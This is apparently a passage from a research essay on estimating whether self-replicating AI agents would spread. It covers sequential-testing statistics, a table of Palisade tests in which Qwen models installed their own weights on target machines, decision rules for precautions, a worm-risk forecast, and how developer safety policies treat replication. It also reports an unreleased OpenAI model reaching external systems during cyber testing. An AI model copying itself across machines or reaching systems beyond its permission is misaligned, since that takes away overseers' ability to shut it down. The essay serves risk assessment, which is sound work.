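In *sequential testing*, evaluators look at the results as they arrive and decide whether to continue. This can save many runs when the answer is clear, but it invalidates ordinary confidence intervals because each look is another chance to mistake random variation for a real effect. If the true R is exactly 1, an evaluator who computes a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, and stops as soon as the interval excludes 1, will wrongly conclude that R is above or below 1 about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Using wider intervals at every look can correct this. With five looks instead of ten, 98.4% intervals keep the overall error at about 5%.

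The posterior distribution doesn't depend on the stopping rule. After nine successes in 47 runs it is Beta(10, 39), whether the evaluator planned 47 runs or stopped because of the ninth success. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about using earlier results to choose what to test next in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. The posterior still combines the prior and data correctly, but it doesn't cap the rate of false alarms. An evaluator who stops the first time the probability of growth reaches 95% will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. It is therefore still worth publishing the stopping rule in advance. The rule is also worth pairing with a published maximum number of runs, because a test of an agent with R close to 1 might otherwise never end.

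Kher and colleagues also use the posterior to choose the next test. Their method keeps a separate Beta distribution for each task and picks the task whose next run should be most informative about how many tasks have a success rate above a chosen level. On two benchmarks for AI agents, it needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than a method that spread runs evenly across tasks. It saved few runs on a set of harmful requests that the model nearly always refused, because there was little left to learn.

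For a replication test, the tasks would be target machines and the level would be a success rate of 1/c, or 20% at five attempts per copy. Starting from flat priors, a first run on an untested machine would reduce the variance of the number of machines above that level by about 0.026, eight times as much as a 48th run on Palisade's first target (about 0.003). But growth depends on the average success rate across machines, not on how many exceed the level, so an evaluator would have to adapt the criterion.

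### When to add targets and when to measure c

More targets are the better purchase when the existing runs all attacked one or two machines. The best number of runs on each target depends on what a new target costs to build. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average success rate is smallest at

runs per target = √((cost of a target / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, the best number of runs per target is nine or ten when building a target costs as much as ten runs, and three when it costs no more than one run.

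Neither option helps much when most of the uncertainty is about c, as in the running example. Evaluators would then do better to survey how many reachable machines have suitable processors and how long intruders keep control of them.

### Three decision rules

Palisade's four Qwen models all install their own weights, so R = c × p applies directly to each. The table assumes five attempts per copy and a flat prior. The upper limit is the top of the 95% Wilson interval.

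| Model | Successes / runs | Estimated R | Upper limit of R | Probability that R exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 / 25 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 / 31 | 0.65 | 1.44 | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 / 47 | 0.96 | 1.63 | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 / 48 | 1.67 | 2.37 | 99% |

Under the model's assumptions, Qwen3.5-35B's copies die out and Qwen3.6-27B's can keep growing with almost any choice of rule. For Qwen3.6-35B and the running example, Qwen3.5-122B, the forecast depends on the rule.

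The simplest rule is to act on the best estimate. In the running example, that estimate is R = 0.96, which predicts eventual extinction, so no special precautions would be taken. The estimate uses all the data without bias in either direction, and it keeps the measurement separate from the decision about how cautious to be. If a safety margin is built into the estimate, others can't easily see how large it is. However, the rule can give false reassurance. If the true R were 1.25, a 47-run test would still produce nine or fewer successes 23% of the time, and anyone following the rule would conclude that the agent was harmless.

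A stricter rule treats growth as possible until the upper limit of R is below 1. In the running example the upper limit is 1.63, so the forecast would still include growth. The argument for this rule is that a developer can lift a needless precaution later, but nobody can recall copies that have spread across many machines. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever says growth is impossible. Developers have endorsed that burden for other risks, at least in principle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that frontier developers make "a strong argument" for safety once their models reach certain capabilities, though Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier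 training run that uses reinforcement learning.

A strict rule will keep raising alarms when samples are small. An agent with a true R of 0.5 would fail to clear the limit in about half of all 47-run tests. Even an agent that never succeeds needs about three failures for every attempt a copy could make to clear it. If nobody can agree on a maximum for c, no number of failures is enough. The rule also treats an agent with a 3% probability of growth the same as one with 97%, so it is a poor guide to which agent needs attention first.

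Weighing outcomes by probability and harm avoids that. Under this rule, a precaution that would prevent the harm is worth taking if

probability of growth × harm > cost of the precaution

In the running example, the chance of lasting growth is 19% if one copy starts the line and about 50% if a hundred do. A precaution against a single escaped copy is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about a fifth of the harm it would prevent. The strongest argument for weighing cost against harm in this way is that people must state the ratio between them, whereas the other two rules assume a ratio without stating it. With many founding copies, acting on the best estimate means acting when the probability of growth passes roughly 50%, which makes sense if the harm is twice the cost of the precaution. Waiting for the upper limit means acting when the probability is above about 2.5%, which makes sense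 if the harm is 40 times the cost.

The harm is hard to quantify. If it is proportional to the number of copies in the twentieth generation, the average over the posterior is 11,600 copies, nearly all of it from success rates above the credible interval. Capping the population at 1,000 hosts in every simulated world reduces that average to about 140, so the decision would depend mostly on a ceiling that nobody has measured. An alternative is to assign a fixed harm to any population that becomes established. Then only the probability of growth matters, and test runs can at least narrow the uncertainty about it. This treats ten thousand copies as just as harmful as ten million, but it still seems the most defensible choice for the running example, because the data provide some evidence about whether the population will grow and almost none about its eventual size.

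### Whether to make such forecasts at all

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argue for explicit numbers in forecasts, though they accept that numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. They estimated how much more damage data-destroying worms would do if AI made the hardest part of building one much easier. Their model covers human misuse and leaves out worms that can rewrite their own code after release. It also has no reproduction number, so its results don't apply directly to rogue agents, but it does show what happens when forecasters must rely on judgement for most of their inputs.

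The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class it multiplies *capability*, the chance that attackers of that kind could launch such a worm within a year, by *willingness*, the chance that at least one of them would if it could. If pᵢ is the result for class i, the expected damage from the first major attack is

(1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)) × damage per attack

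The bracket is the probability that at least one class attacks.

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The first wave had 21 respondents and the second had 17, only four of them experts. In the model, expected damage rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to do the hardest part. The top of each 90% interval was roughly 10 to 100 times the bottom. The groups' middle estimates usually agreed to within a factor of ten, despite sharp disagreement about the inputs, especially how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-tier attackers were.

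That last result supports their main defence of using numbers. They argue that intuition is biased too, and that two people who both call a risk "serious" may never discover that they disagree about the risk from states but agree about the risk from criminals. Splitting the estimate into parts reveals the disagreement, they say, and even an order-of-magnitude estimate can guide a decision. They also asked respondents for the overall risk directly, to check the model's structure. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% in the AI scenario, and the median superforecaster put it at 15%. In both groups, that was at least three times the estimate without further AI progress.

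The same report also contains evidence for the sceptics. Its middle forecasts had AI reaching the assumed capability around 2030, but Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative, after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Halstead and Righetti could at least compare their baseline with history, since two worms had each caused over $1 billion of damage since 2009, whereas forecasters of AI replication have no past outbreak to use.

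Another objection is that explicit forecasts can become a condition for taking a risk seriously. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi calls it a doomed approach to defend only against threats that one can lay out in detail, and singles out autonomous replication. One can accept this argument against waiting for a convincing forecast and still publish an uncertain one. Halstead and Righetti recommend numbers as a complement to qualitative judgement. For replication, their defence supports a forecast that shows its counts, assumed c and range for R, but gives little support to a single headline figure such as 13,000 copies.

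### Replication in the developers' own policies

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI currently makes autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, according to the policies that Air and colleagues reviewed in May 2026. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, would have required "ASL-3" protections, a stricter set of security and deployment measures, for an agent that could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this threshold to a "checkpoint", which prompts further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards. The company explained that the original threshold was a placeholder while it learned more about potential threats, and that replication at the levels first considered did not call for ASL-3.

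Air and colleagues report that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Version 3.4, in force since July, also omits it. Anthropic no longer ties future capabilities to fixed safety levels, and its table now covers two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A replicating agent could still fall under misalignment if it had the access and ability to commit serious sabotage, but a high replication rate alone would not qualify.

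OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a Research Category, a label for capabilities that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category. OpenAI says it is developing threat models and evaluations for these capabilities. Air and colleagues conclude that replication therefore no longer gates OpenAI's releases. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, however, counts the inability to reliably shut down a model as a loss-of-control risk, which would describe a spreading population of copies well.

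The category may not last. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. Even if OpenAI keeps the category, neither company's policy applies to Alibaba's Qwen models, the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests.
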